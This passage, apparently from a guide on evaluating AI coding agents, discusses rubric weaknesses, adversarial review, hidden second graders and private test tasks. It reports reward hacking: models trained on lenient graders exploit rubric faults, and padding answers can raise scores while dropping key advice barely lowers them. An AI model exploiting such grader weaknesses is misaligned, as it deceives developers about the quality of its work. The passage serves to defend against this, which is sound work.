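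Adversarial review looks for weaknesses in scoring criteria before anyone can train on them. FrontierCode tries to get bad solutions past its own criteria, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in generated rubrics before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its medical rubrics by editing answers and measuring how the score changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

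The same check on `tally` takes a minute. A's patch scores 0.6 on the five-criterion rubric without blockers. Breaking the default output would lower the score by 0.3, and adding tests and a README entry would bring it back to 0.6. A rubric that gives both versions the same score is a poor training target, and the task-setter can discover this without running an agent. But reviewers can miss weaknesses that a later model may find.

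A second score can reveal weaknesses that reviewers missed. SpecBench's hidden tests and the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* do this. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models on a lenient test grader and uses a strict one only for auditing. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they ran it only once every 20 steps.

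People will be tempted to act on the second score. If a developer discards every version that does badly on it, the second score becomes part of the selection process, and with enough attempts some version will get past both graders. The registered plan should specify how often anyone may look at the second score and what will happen if the two scores diverge. After using the second score to reject a version, the evaluator needs fresh hidden tasks to judge the replacement.

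A team comparing two agents on its own code can avoid much of this trouble. It can choose recent private tasks that neither agent's developer has seen, keep the rubric private until the runs are over, and write new tasks for the next comparison. The scores don't need to be comparable from year to year, as long as both agents attempt the same tasks in each comparison.
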